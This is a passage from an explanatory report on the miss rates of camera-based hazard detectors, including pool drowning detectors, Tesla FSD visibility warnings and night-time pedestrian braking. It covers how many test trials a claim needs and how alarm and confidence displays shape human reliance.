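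YOLOv8n drew no box for its worst misses, and no threshold above zero can recover those. If a detector draws no box for more than 5% of hazards, it can meet a 5% limit on misses only by sounding the alarm for every image. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes a similar obstacle in a 2023 study of railway signals. That study enlarged the detectors' boxes until they covered enough of the signals, but this cannot help when there is no box, and two of the three detectors could not meet the limit.

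### Fog and darkness

Taylor and colleagues also measured how many objects a standard detector missed in road images when conditions differed from those in the calibration set. They allowed it to miss 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog. In a second collection of images, with a threshold set on clear days, it missed between 28% and 36% at night.

Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back to 20%, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 false detections per image. A detector with that many false detections has in effect stopped working, even though it meets its limit on misses. The method also requires the system to know which condition it is in, and the study's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

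They propose to replace the weather-specific thresholds with a calibrated probability for each box. The software would keep a box if its probability is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss. This is the textbook cost rule again, with λ as the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The proposed method needs no weather label, but it can only keep or discard boxes the detector has already drawn.

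A detector's confidence may give no warning that conditions have changed. According to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), confidence scores often become poorly calibrated in new conditions. Temperature scaling, which uses labelled examples to adjust these scores, assumes that the examples come from the same conditions as the later pictures. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 detector designed to reject images it could not handle. On unfamiliar driving footage, it missed 58% of objects, but only 13% of its detections were wrong, so anyone who reviewed only the detections would have thought it was working fairly well.

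### Checking the view itself

The detector therefore needs checks that don't depend on its own detections. The simplest are image-quality checks, in which software measures how much of the picture is pure white, how sharp the edges are and whether successive frames differ at all. Comparing frames is necessary because a frozen picture of a calm pool can pass the other two checks even if it is an hour old.

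Markers at known positions test more directly whether the detector can see. An installer could fix dark tiles to the bottom of the pool and have the software check for each one every few seconds. If several neighbouring tiles disappear and no swimmer is above them, the detector can't see that part of the pool. The markers should be about as hard to see as the hazard, since a large black-and-white board may still be visible in water cloudy enough to hide a child. A vehicle's surroundings keep changing, so it can't depend on fixed markers and has to rely more on image quality and other sensors.

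Tests for unfamiliar input look for pictures unlike those in the training set. One common approach records the model's internal activity on the training pictures and measures how far the activity on a new picture differs from it. This can flag a new banner on the wall that hides no one, and it can pass a picture as ordinary even though it contains a swimmer the model can't recognise. If 1% of normal pictures exceed the warning limit and the software checks once a second, it will give 360 false warnings in a ten-hour day unless it waits for the problem to persist.

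Engineers can also train a second model to predict when the detector is missing something. *LFA* (2026) does this for driving cameras. Earlier monitors learned to predict a drop in the detector's average accuracy, which can stay high when the detector misses one person. *LFA*'s monitor instead learns from pictures labelled as errors if the detector missed any object. *TRIM* points out that earlier monitors also process each frame alone, even though seeing a person a moment ago is good evidence that someone is there now. Such monitors have their own misses and false alarms, and their training pictures may be missing the same conditions that the detector's are.

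### "Cannot see" as a fault

When a check fails, the system should enter a separate "cannot see" state and alert the supervisor. If it stays silent, a lifeguard will assume that all is well.

A US standard for home pools, ASTM F3698, already requires drowning detection systems to indicate low visibility to their users, who may be parents in the kitchen, and to signal a possible drowning within 30 seconds (DIN Media, *Standard Specification for Computer-vision Drowning Detection Systems for Residential Swimming Pools*, 2024). Daley (2024), writing for the standards body ASTM International, says such cameras help with scanning the pool but do not replace supervision.

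If people rely on the detector for part of the watch, an indicator light is not enough, and the owner has to decide in advance what each fault requires, such as sending a lifeguard to the affected end of the pool or closing that end. The warning should name the area, because a lifeguard who is told only that one of nine cameras has a problem won't know which area to watch.

In the earlier illustrative glare example, the lifeguard and the detector both missed 4.25% of drownings. Suppose a "cannot see" warning makes the lifeguard move to the other side of the pool, where the glare is weaker. For the one drowning in ten that happens in glare, the lifeguard's miss rate then falls from 55% to 20%. The share that both miss becomes:

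0.1 × 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.020

That is less than half the earlier figure, although the detector has not improved. The result depends on the detector continuing to send drowning alarms while the warning is on. The detector still found 35% of the drownings in glare, and if the software switched it off during the warning, its overall miss rate would rise from 20% to 23.5%.

The owner should log any time when the detector signals that it cannot see as time without protection. The accuracy figures should include those hours because swimmers were still in the water, although a supplier might prefer to leave them out because the detector had signalled that it could not see. Frequent warnings can also lead people to ignore them, especially if the same fault appears every sunny afternoon. A blind, a polarising filter or another camera can provide a lasting fix for a regular fault.

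### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator is investigating whether a warning of this kind works in millions of Tesla cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible, and it relies entirely on cameras. Separate software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

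NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and cites nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In such cases, FSD neither responds to the hazard nor warns the driver in time that it may not see it.

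Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. The agency notes that Tesla has announced another change, "direct photon-counting", which the company says eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. Even if it does, fog and dust would still impair them.

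NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 questions that a buyer of almost any camera-based detector could use as a checklist. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. For the software that judges visibility, NHTSA requests the threshold and the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Tesla must also describe any changes it made to reduce false braking in poor visibility and how those changes affected the miss rate.

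A 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and how it tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert annoys drivers less when it is wrong, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it.

Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the changes to reduce false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December, news outlets had reported neither a recall nor a closure.

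## Testing whether the miss rate is low enough

NHTSA can look for failures among millions of Teslas, but a pool's owner has almost no emergencies to learn from. Recording 300 real incidents would take six years even across a hundred pools like the example, and the supplier would probably have changed the software by then. *Drowning Detection Systems*, a report by the gym and leisure centre trade body ukactive, includes a 2019 survey of British lifeguards. Of the 540 who had worked with a drowning detector, only 70 said it had ever alerted them to a drowning casualty.

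Testers therefore stage hazards. They sink a dummy in a pool, pull a mannequin across a test track or carry a replica gun through a scanner. How much they can learn from such a test depends on how many hazards they stage and how closely these resemble real ones.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a detector misses a share m of hazards, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is:

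(1 − m)ⁿ

A detector that misses 1% of hazards has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. If a detector does get through 300 trials without a miss, the result therefore supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A detector with a higher miss rate would produce that result less than one time in 20. The rule of three gives the general shortcut that after n trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

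The table gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below the limit. Each miss during the test increases that number.

| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 | about 7,750 |

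The tester should choose the number of trials and the number of allowed misses beforehand. Otherwise, a supplier could keep adding trials after each miss until the result looked good enough.

Short tests can also fail good detectors. Suppose a pool's owner wants to be confident that a detector misses fewer than 20% of drownings, and passes it only if it misses at most three of 37 trials. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% would fail about half the time. With 100 trials and 13 allowed misses, it would pass 88% of the time, while a detector that misses 20% would pass less than 5% of the time.

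These calculations assume independent trials. If testers drop a dummy ten times at each of 30 spots, the ten results from one spot will tend to be similar because the camera angle and the light are the same. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of trials at each spot and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and a run with no misses supports a miss rate below about 5%, not 1%. Testing at 30 more spots would add far more information than ten more drops at each of the original spots.

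A large number of trials doesn't help estimate the miss rate if someone has removed the misses. In *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) started with 6,919 track tests of automatic braking. They excluded invalid trials, outliers and trials in which the car did not brake automatically, which left 5,894 trials of 212 vehicles. This was reasonable for studying how cars brake when they do respond, but a miss rate calculated from the remaining trials would be close to zero.

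### The pool standards

ISO 20380 is ISO's current standard for public pool systems that detect a motionless body on the bottom. It dates from 2017, and ISO confirmed it in May 2023. According to the standard, these systems may not detect people floating on or just below the surface. The standard does not apply to home pools or to basins smaller than 150 square metres.

In the main test, testers divide a pool without swimmers into a grid and sink a dummy in the middle of each square. ukactive describes the dummy as 65 to 100 centimetres long, weighing 4 to 10 kilograms and wearing a woman's dark one-piece swimsuit. The alarm must sound within two seconds of a fixed set-off time, which can be at most 15 seconds after the dummy comes to rest. The system passes if it detects the dummy in at least 80% of positions. In a separate test for false alarms, a swimmer stands still at five places in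 shallow water for 35 to 40 seconds each, and the system may sound the alarm at no more than two of them.

The standard also limits false alarms to an average of five a day per basin over 30 days. Owners can check this limit much more easily than the limit on misses, because a detector at the limit would produce about 150 false alarms in the month, enough to estimate its daily average to within about one alarm. But the count leaves out false alarms from activities such as aqua-aerobics, so lifeguards may hear more than five alarms on some days.

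A newer draft, ISO/DIS 20288, covers what people do before they come to rest on the bottom. ISO defines three behaviours:

- **Submersion with struggle:** the swimmer stays within 2 metres, moves up and down, and goes under at least three times, for at least 20 of 45 seconds in total.
- **Submersion without struggle:** the swimmer sinks and stays under for 30 seconds, moving less than 4 metres sideways.
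- **Inactivity at the surface:** the swimmer floats face down without apparent movement for 45 seconds, although the test procedure also gives 30.

A trained person or a mannequin acts out one behaviour in each 4 by 4 metre test area. The system must detect at least 80% of all trials and at least 60% of the trials of each behaviour. After an initial setup phase, it may average 15 false notifications a day per basin, three times as many as the current standard allows. Some increase is understandable, because behaviour in the water is harder to judge than a body lying still. At that rate, the example pool would have almost 11,000 false notifications for each real incident.

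ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft on 6 February 2026. The draft is not yet a published standard, so the numbers may change.

The draft deals with earlier behaviour, but a system that passes its test can still raise the alarm too late for some pools. At the example pool, help takes 40 seconds to arrive after an alarm, and the limit is 60 seconds. If the alarm sounds 15 seconds after a swimmer goes still, help arrives after 55 seconds. If a swimmer loses consciousness and sinks without a struggle, the system may wait 30 seconds to raise the alarm, and help arrives after 70. A buyer therefore has to check the set-off time as well as the certificate.

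### What a pass proves

The draft's sample report for a 25 by 15 metre pool has 24 positions. To reach 80%, the system must detect at least 20 of the 24 staged emergencies, since 19 would be just over 79%. The tests that ukactive ran under the current standard averaged 48 positions per pool, and a system would have to detect at least 39 of 48 to reach 80%.

| True detection rate | Chance of passing with 24 positions | Chance of passing with 48 positions |
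|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 11% | 6% |
| 80% | 46% | 50% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% |

The test therefore rejects most poor systems. But with 24 positions, a system with a true detection rate of 70% still passes about one time in nine. If the supplier can repeat the test, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 30%. The buyer should ask for the results of every attempt, including those before the last adjustment.

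Barely passing the test is also weak evidence of a low miss rate, because four misses in 24 trials are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 34% at 95% confidence. In the break-even calculation for the example pool, a detector that misses 34% of drownings does net harm once the lifeguard misses more than about 26% of the swimmers the detector missed, compared with 42% at the assumed miss rate of 20%. Even no misses in 24 trials would support only a miss rate below about 12%.

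The rule for each behaviour is even looser. If the testers divide the 24 trials equally, each behaviour gets eight, and a system can miss three of the eight and still pass with a detection rate of 62.5%. A system that misses three of the eight swimmers who sink without a struggle and detects all the others has an overall miss rate of 12.5% in the test. At a pool where half of all drownings happen without a struggle, the same results imply a miss rate of about 19%.

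The draft only recommends dividing the trials equally between behaviours, and requires just one trial of each. A system that detects 30% of people floating face down has a 30% chance of passing a single trial, compared with 6% for eight trials. Older people may be at greater risk of a sudden collapse, so an owner whose regular swimmers include many of them should insist on more trials of the quiet behaviours.

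The daily check in ISO 20380 could supply much more evidence. Staff must sink the dummy at a random position every day before opening, as well as repeat the full test every six months. A detector that finds exactly 80% of dummies would fail the daily check about 73 times a year. The standard requires staff to take appropriate action after a failure but, as ukactive points out, doesn't define it. A single failure is weak evidence about the miss rate, but if staff at a pool that opens daily record every result, they will have 365 trials after a year. A log without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% for that dummy in an empty pool.

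Few pools seem to keep such records. ukactive planned to analyse pools' own test results but dropped the idea because so few were available. Staff at some of the pools it visited could not remember ever running the full test, which takes three or four people about 90 minutes to two hours.

### Four systems tested in 2019

In 2019, ukactive tested four drowning detectors, each at a different 25-metre pool, with funding from Sport England. It ran the ISO test in the empty pools, then a shorter version with at least ten people swimming. It repeated both tests with a more lifelike dummy that was the size of an eight-year-old, wore swimming trunks and came in light and dark skin tones. The manufacturers knew about the tests, and ukactive agreed not to publish separate results for each system.

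| Test | Trials | Within 2 seconds of the set time | Within 15 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dummy, empty pool | 192 | 46% | 70% | 84% |
| Standard dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 36% | 41% | 81% |
| Child-sized dummy, empty pool | 192 | 48% | 69% | 85% |
| Child-sized dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 22% | 33% | 66% |

None of the four systems would have passed the ISO test that day. In an empty pool, the best system sounded its alarm within the two-second window in only 60% of positions. But many of the failures were alarms that came too early, which would help a drowning swimmer. When ukactive also accepted alarms up to five seconds early, the average success rate rose from 46% to 73%. The testers had to judge by eye when the dummy stopped moving, so starting the stopwatch late could also turn a success into a failure.

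ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project*, a summary of the results, suggests allowing more leeway for early alarms. That seems sensible as long as the limit on false alarms stays in place, because alarms that sound sooner will also go off for more swimmers who are only holding their breath.

Swimmers mainly slowed the systems down. With swimmers present, accepting alarms up to five seconds early raised the standard dummy's score only from 36% to 39%, so early alarms don't explain the results. Accepting alarms up to five seconds late as well raised it to 62%. An owner who looked only at detections within 30 seconds would have seen almost no change when swimmers were present.

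Results also varied widely between pools, which the average doesn't show. With swimmers present, one pool's system found every standard dummy within 30 seconds, while another's found 46%. Since each system was at a different pool, the results can't show whether the software or the building caused the difference. At one pool, a series of problems with the system during the empty-pool test also lowered the average.

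Detection was worse in the corners than in the rest of the water. With swimmers present, the systems found the standard dummy in 9 of 16 corner trials (56%) and the child-sized one in 25 of 64 (39%). ukactive gives 52% for both, which doesn't match its own counts, and concludes that the type of dummy made no difference in corners. Sixteen trials with the standard dummy are too few to tell. ISO's test places the dummy in the middle of each grid square, so it doesn't cover the corners themselves. The Taipei detector's blind spot was in a corner, according to the city. Detection was also worse where the dummy lay on a sloping floor.

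ukactive found no consistent effect of skin tone or swimwear. In empty pools, the light-skinned dummy in light trunks scored highest, at 90%. With swimmers present, it scored lowest, at 46%, compared with 92% for the dark-skinned dummy in dark trunks. ukactive attributes the reversal to individual circumstances. But the gap is 11 detections against 22 out of 24 each, which is large for chance alone, even allowing for the choice of the two extremes. All four pools also had white floors, against which a pale dummy is harder to see when the water is moving. The trials came from only four pools, so this remains a suspicion, but a buyer with a white-tiled pool has good reason to repeat the comparison.

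Suppliers have had seven years to improve their software, so these percentages don't describe the products on sale in 2026, but they show how much results depend on the test. A German guideline from June 2019 requires tests in conditions close to normal use, with a pass mark of 90%. Testers may use an adult or a dummy with movable limbs, in swimwear that stands out as little as possible from the pool, but the guideline allows more time for detection than ISO does. It sets no minimum number of swimmers, so one pool's test can still be much easier than another's.

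### Comparison with lifeguards

Lifeguards also miss dummies. In 2001, the American lifeguard-training company Jeff Ellis & Associates ran more than 500 tests in which staff secretly placed a dummy on the bottom of a pool while lifeguards were on duty. The lifeguards took an average of 1 minute 14 seconds to notice the dummy. They noticed it within 10 seconds in 9% of tests and within 30 seconds in 43% (Brener and Oostman, 2002).

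The detectors in the British tests were about as good as the lifeguards or slightly worse, once the time a lifeguard needs to respond to an alarm is included. With swimmers present, the detectors found 81% and 66% of dummies within 30 seconds, but those times end when the alarm sounds. A lifeguard still has to receive the alert and look, which takes 15 seconds at the example pool. For a lifeguard to recognise the emergency within 30 seconds, the alarm therefore has to sound within 15, which happened in 41% of trials with the standard dummy and 33% with the child-sized one.

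The comparison is still rough, because the pools, dummies and dates were different. A dummy on the bottom also gives lifeguards no earlier signs of trouble, such as a weak swimmer drifting into deep water. Lifeguards could therefore do better in real emergencies than they did with dummies.

The break-even calculation requires h′, the lifeguard's miss rate on the drownings that the detector missed, which neither set of tests measured. To measure it, the owner would have to stage emergencies with the lifeguard on duty and the detector running, and record separately whether each detected them. Only the trials that the detector misses count towards h′, so if it misses 20%, the owner needs about 150 trials to get 30 that count. Thirty are enough to distinguish an h′ of 0.10 from 0.42, but not 0.30 from 0.42. The lifeguards must not know when a trial is coming, and someone else has to watch the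 swimmers during the trials.

### Reflective clothing and automatic brakes

A detector can pass a standard test and still fail completely on people who look different from the test dummy. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, showed this with automatic brakes at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 car models at 25 miles an hour towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, white, a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

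The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials, but no car's rate was close to that average. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. The differences between kinds of clothing were just as large. The table shows some of the average speed reductions with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The brighter setting, 20 lux, is the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

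| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reflective strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a person, but the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for them at any light level. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected a set of separate pieces instead of a whole person. The Subaru's only collision also involved the strips, at the middle light level.

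The Honda had earned IIHS's second-highest rating, "advanced", in an earlier night-time test with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. The rating was a sound measure of how the car responded to those dummies, but a road worker could easily have assumed the car would respond as well to them. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage makers to design their software too narrowly, and recommend more varied clothing. Pool testers who use only one dummy in a dark swimsuit have the same problem. An independent tester can reduce this problem by keeping some dummies, clothes and positions secret until the day of the test.

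The experiment had at most three trials for each combination of clothing, lighting and crossing direction, and it stopped early when a car consistently failed to respond. It therefore shows a serious weakness but doesn't give a precise miss rate. The strips were also on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow.

A later test by AAA, the American motoring association, included real high-visibility work clothing. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found that cars avoided the pedestrian target in 60% of night-time trials, up from none in 2019. In daylight, the clothing did not worsen performance, and the cars avoided a collision 95% of the time, according to Carrier Management (2025). At night, it helped some cars avoid the target and stopped others from detecting it at all.

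If a car never detects pedestrians wearing reflective strips, how much that matters depends on who uses the road. Where one pedestrian in 100 wears them, the failure raises the car's overall miss rate by only about one percentage point. At night-time roadworks, where almost everyone wears them, the car may detect hardly anyone. A buyer should therefore weight the miss rate for each condition by how common that condition is expected to be at the site, and set a separate limit for any condition in which a failure would be unacceptable.

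Measuring the miss rate separately for each condition requires more trials. If a tester divides 300 trials among ten conditions, 30 trials without a miss in one condition support only the claim that the miss rate there is below about 10%. Supporting 1% in all ten would take about 3,000 trials. Few owners can afford that, so they have to choose which conditions to test. For a pool, the corners, glare, a crowded session and a small child are better choices than ten versions of an adult in clear water. Each result at 95% confidence also has up to a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so with ten borderline conditions, the chance that at least one result is too optimistic could be as high as 40%.

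### Evolv's claims and its tests

Suppliers sometimes promise more than any test could support. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, sued Evolv, the maker of the weapon scanners that Nashville's schools later bought. The FTC challenged Evolv's claims that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items.

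According to the complaint, a scanner at one school failed to detect a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a false-alarm rate of about 50%. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from misrepresenting what its scanners can detect or how often they raise false alarms, and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

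In 2022 BBC News reported on a private version of an assessment by a US research centre for stadium security, in which the scanner missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%). That result is consistent with a true miss rate from about 22% to 63%. The test was too small to measure the miss rate well, but a single miss is enough to disprove a claim to detect every weapon. Even if the scanner had found the knife all 24 times, the test would have supported only the conclusion that the miss rate for that type of knife was below about 12%.

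## Showing people how sure the detector is

The pool's owner learns the detector's miss rate from a staged test, but the lifeguard sees only what the detector displays. When an alert arrives at the example pool, the lifeguard has about ten seconds to look and decide. There is no alert for almost all of the shift, and what the screen shows during that time can affect how carefully the lifeguard watches the water.

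### What a lifeguard can use in ten seconds

| Display | What the lifeguard can do with it |
|---|---|
| Single alarm with a location | Look at that spot immediately |
| Graded alarm ("possible" or "probable") | Look either way, but get up at once for the higher grade |
| Confidence figure, such as 83% | Very little, because the lifeguard has to look whatever the number is |
| Picture of the swimmer | Pick out the right person in a crowd, at the cost of a second or two looking at the watch |
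| Alarm, location and picture together | Look at the spot first, and use the picture only if it isn't obvious who is in trouble |

How much information a supervisor can use depends partly on how much time they have. A driver about to hit someone has time only for a single alarm, while a plant operator with ten minutes to act can study a graph of the readings. A remote reviewer of gun alerts has little to go on except the picture, so image quality matters most for that job.

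True alarms are so rare at a pool that a correctly calibrated confidence figure would be about 0.02% on a typical alert. A lifeguard who saw that number five times a day might reasonably stop checking the alerts. An uncorrected score of 83% would encourage a quick response at first, but staff would soon learn that nearly all of these alerts were false.

### Experiments on graded alarms

A graded alarm compares the detector's score with at least two thresholds, a lower one for a warning and a higher one for a full alarm. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this in 1988, expecting people to act directly on full alarms and check only the warnings. Their experiment, which had just four participants, found a benefit over a single alarm only when the workload was heavy. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with a graded alarm responded to fewer alerts overall but to more of the true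 ones, especially when busy.

Wiczorek and Manzey later tested 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals while a detector checked a container every eight seconds, and they could repair any container they thought was faulty. The single and graded versions both flagged 68 of every 100 containers. The single alarm showed red for all 68. The graded one showed red for 16, of which 14 were faulty, and amber for the other 52, most of which were fine. Half the participants could also open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

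| Alert | No picture: repaired | Picture available: repaired at once | Picture available: checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | About two-thirds | 1% | 92% |
| Graded, red | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Graded, amber | 31% | 1% | 92% |

Without the picture, participants with the graded alarm acted on nearly every red alert but ignored more than two-thirds of the amber ones. They still made fewer wrong decisions than participants with the single alarm. With the picture, both groups made equally good decisions, but those with the graded alarm had more time to order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect now affected mainly the amber alerts, and it largely disappeared when people could check the picture.

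Adding grades may achieve little, because people tend to simplify them. *Do we really need more stages?*, a study by Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, included a system with three grades of alert, which participants could not check. Ten of the 14 people who used it ignored most of the lowest-grade alerts, 18% of which were true. The group that missed the fewest faults had a single alarm with a high threshold. That alarm overlooked more faults than the other systems did, but participants responded to almost all of its alerts. However, 69% of those alerts were true, so the result is weak evidence about a pool, where even a high threshold produces mostly false alarms.

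Showing degrees of certainty can also make good advice less useful. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 students searched baggage X-rays for forbidden items with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. At 90%, students who saw only "danger" or "safe" did slightly better than the aid alone. When the aid also used "warning" and "possible safe", their sensitivity (d′) fell to 1.87, below the aid's own 2.56. Perhaps the less certain messages encouraged them to overrule a system that was usually right. Only six students worked at each reliability level, so the finding needs to be replicated.

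### A graded alarm at the example pool

The owner of the example pool could build a graded alarm from the high and middle thresholds in the earlier illustrative test. "Probable" alerts would cover 63% of drownings, with one false alarm a day. "Possible" alerts would cover another 17%, with four false alarms a day. But only about one in 1,160 "probable" alerts and one in 17,000 "possible" alerts would be a real drowning, so both words would mislead anyone who took them literally.

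Whether grading saves lives depends on how people treat the lower grade. Suppose lifeguards leave 1% of "probable" alerts unanswered and, as before, miss 30% of the drownings that the detector misses. If r₂ is the share of "possible" alerts that they leave unanswered:

total miss rate = 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.01 + 0.17 × r₂

With a single alarm, the total is 7.6%. The graded alarm does better only if r₂ is below about 6%. If lifeguards neglected "possible" alerts as often as the chemical-plant participants neglected amber alerts they couldn't check, the total would be 18.4%, compared with 10% for the lone lifeguard. If they responded to 93% of them, as participants with the picture did, it would be 7.8%. This comparison favors the single alarm, because the experiment's participants responded to only 93% of those alerts too. Like the earlier calculations, it also counts every unanswered alert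 as a missed drowning.

Lifeguards can usually check an alert by looking at the water, so a graded alarm could work at a pool if the rule for the lower grade is "look from where you are" and never "ignore if busy". "Look" and "go" would be better labels than "possible" and "probable" because they are instructions and don't imply a probability.

### Confidence figures and heatmaps

Designers often add a confidence percentage or a heatmap to help people tell good advice from bad. A heatmap colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the model. In recent experiments, these have often changed how much advice people follow without making them better at spotting the model's mistakes.

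In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 radiographers and students on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image first without AI feedback, then with a heatmap, and finally with the model's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The model was right in only 12 of the 21 cases and gave one of its wrong diagnoses with 99.3% confidence.

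| Cases | Accuracy alone | With heatmap | With diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Injury or disease present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap made participants miss more real problems, a statistically clear effect. The improvement when the model was right was also statistically clear, but the decline when it was wrong was not. In those wrong cases, students lost 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. The diagnosis and the percentage appeared together, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the percentage. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also reports that wrong advice often lowered diagnostic performance and that experts were less likely to follow it.

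Even accurate confidence figures may not help if people and the model struggle with the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment where people accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve because they also found the low-confidence cases difficult. Glare causes the same problem at a pool, because a low score leaves the lifeguard relying on their own eyes when they can't see well either. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

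Explaining an AI's predictions can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own. Seeing the AI's predictions improved their accuracy, but adding explanations only made them more confident. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians moved their estimates strongly towards the model's prediction when they saw it. Explanations then raised their confidence again but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model.

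Displayed uncertainty can also make people follow a model less. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested this in a lie-detection task. Participants were less likely to blindly accept the model's accusations when they had information about its performance and uncertainty, but they also rejected confident accusations they should have accepted. Those who departed further from the model's advice tended to believe, wrongly, that people are usually better than AI at detecting lies. An experienced lifeguard might dismiss a correct alert for a similar reason.

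People can learn how well a system's confidence predicts its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants adapted to an AI whose confidence was too high, too low or reversed, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But they needed experience to adapt, and true alerts at the example pool are too rare to provide it, so the confidence score is more useful in the engineers' log than on the lifeguard's watch.

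### Silence as a message

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety, regardless of the system's miss rate. They write about hospitals, but their reasoning would also apply to a pool. The more people trust a detector, the more the absence of an alert reassures them, and when they are busy, that reassurance also gives them a reason to stop looking. If a hazard then goes unnoticed, the record shows a human oversight, because the detector produced nothing to log.

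One example is an X-ray system that finds 95% of lung nodules. The hospital requires radiologists to record their own opinion before they see any area the system has marked. When the system marks nothing, the requirement doesn't apply, so radiologists may look less carefully for the 5% of nodules it misses. The example is weak because a hospital could require an opinion on every image before revealing any result. But a lifeguard watching a continuous scene has no natural point at which to record an opinion.

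Omission trust is a proposed construct that has had very little direct testing. Karraz and Shahin developed it from existing theory and a review of 52 publications, without running an experiment. It overlaps with reliance and with the omission errors that many researchers already count as automation bias. Karraz and Shahin separate it from automation bias by limiting that term to cases in which the system makes an active recommendation. Their more distinctive claim, that silence reassures people even when they know the miss rate, still needs testing.

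The closest evidence comes from *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), in which 152 volunteers searched breast X-rays for cancers with an aid that missed one cancer in three. The volunteers missed more cancers when every image carried a message, including "cancer absent" or "cancer not likely", than when only suspicious images did. An explicit all-clear therefore seems more dangerous than no message. The experiment had no group without an aid, so it can't show how much harm a missing message does by itself.

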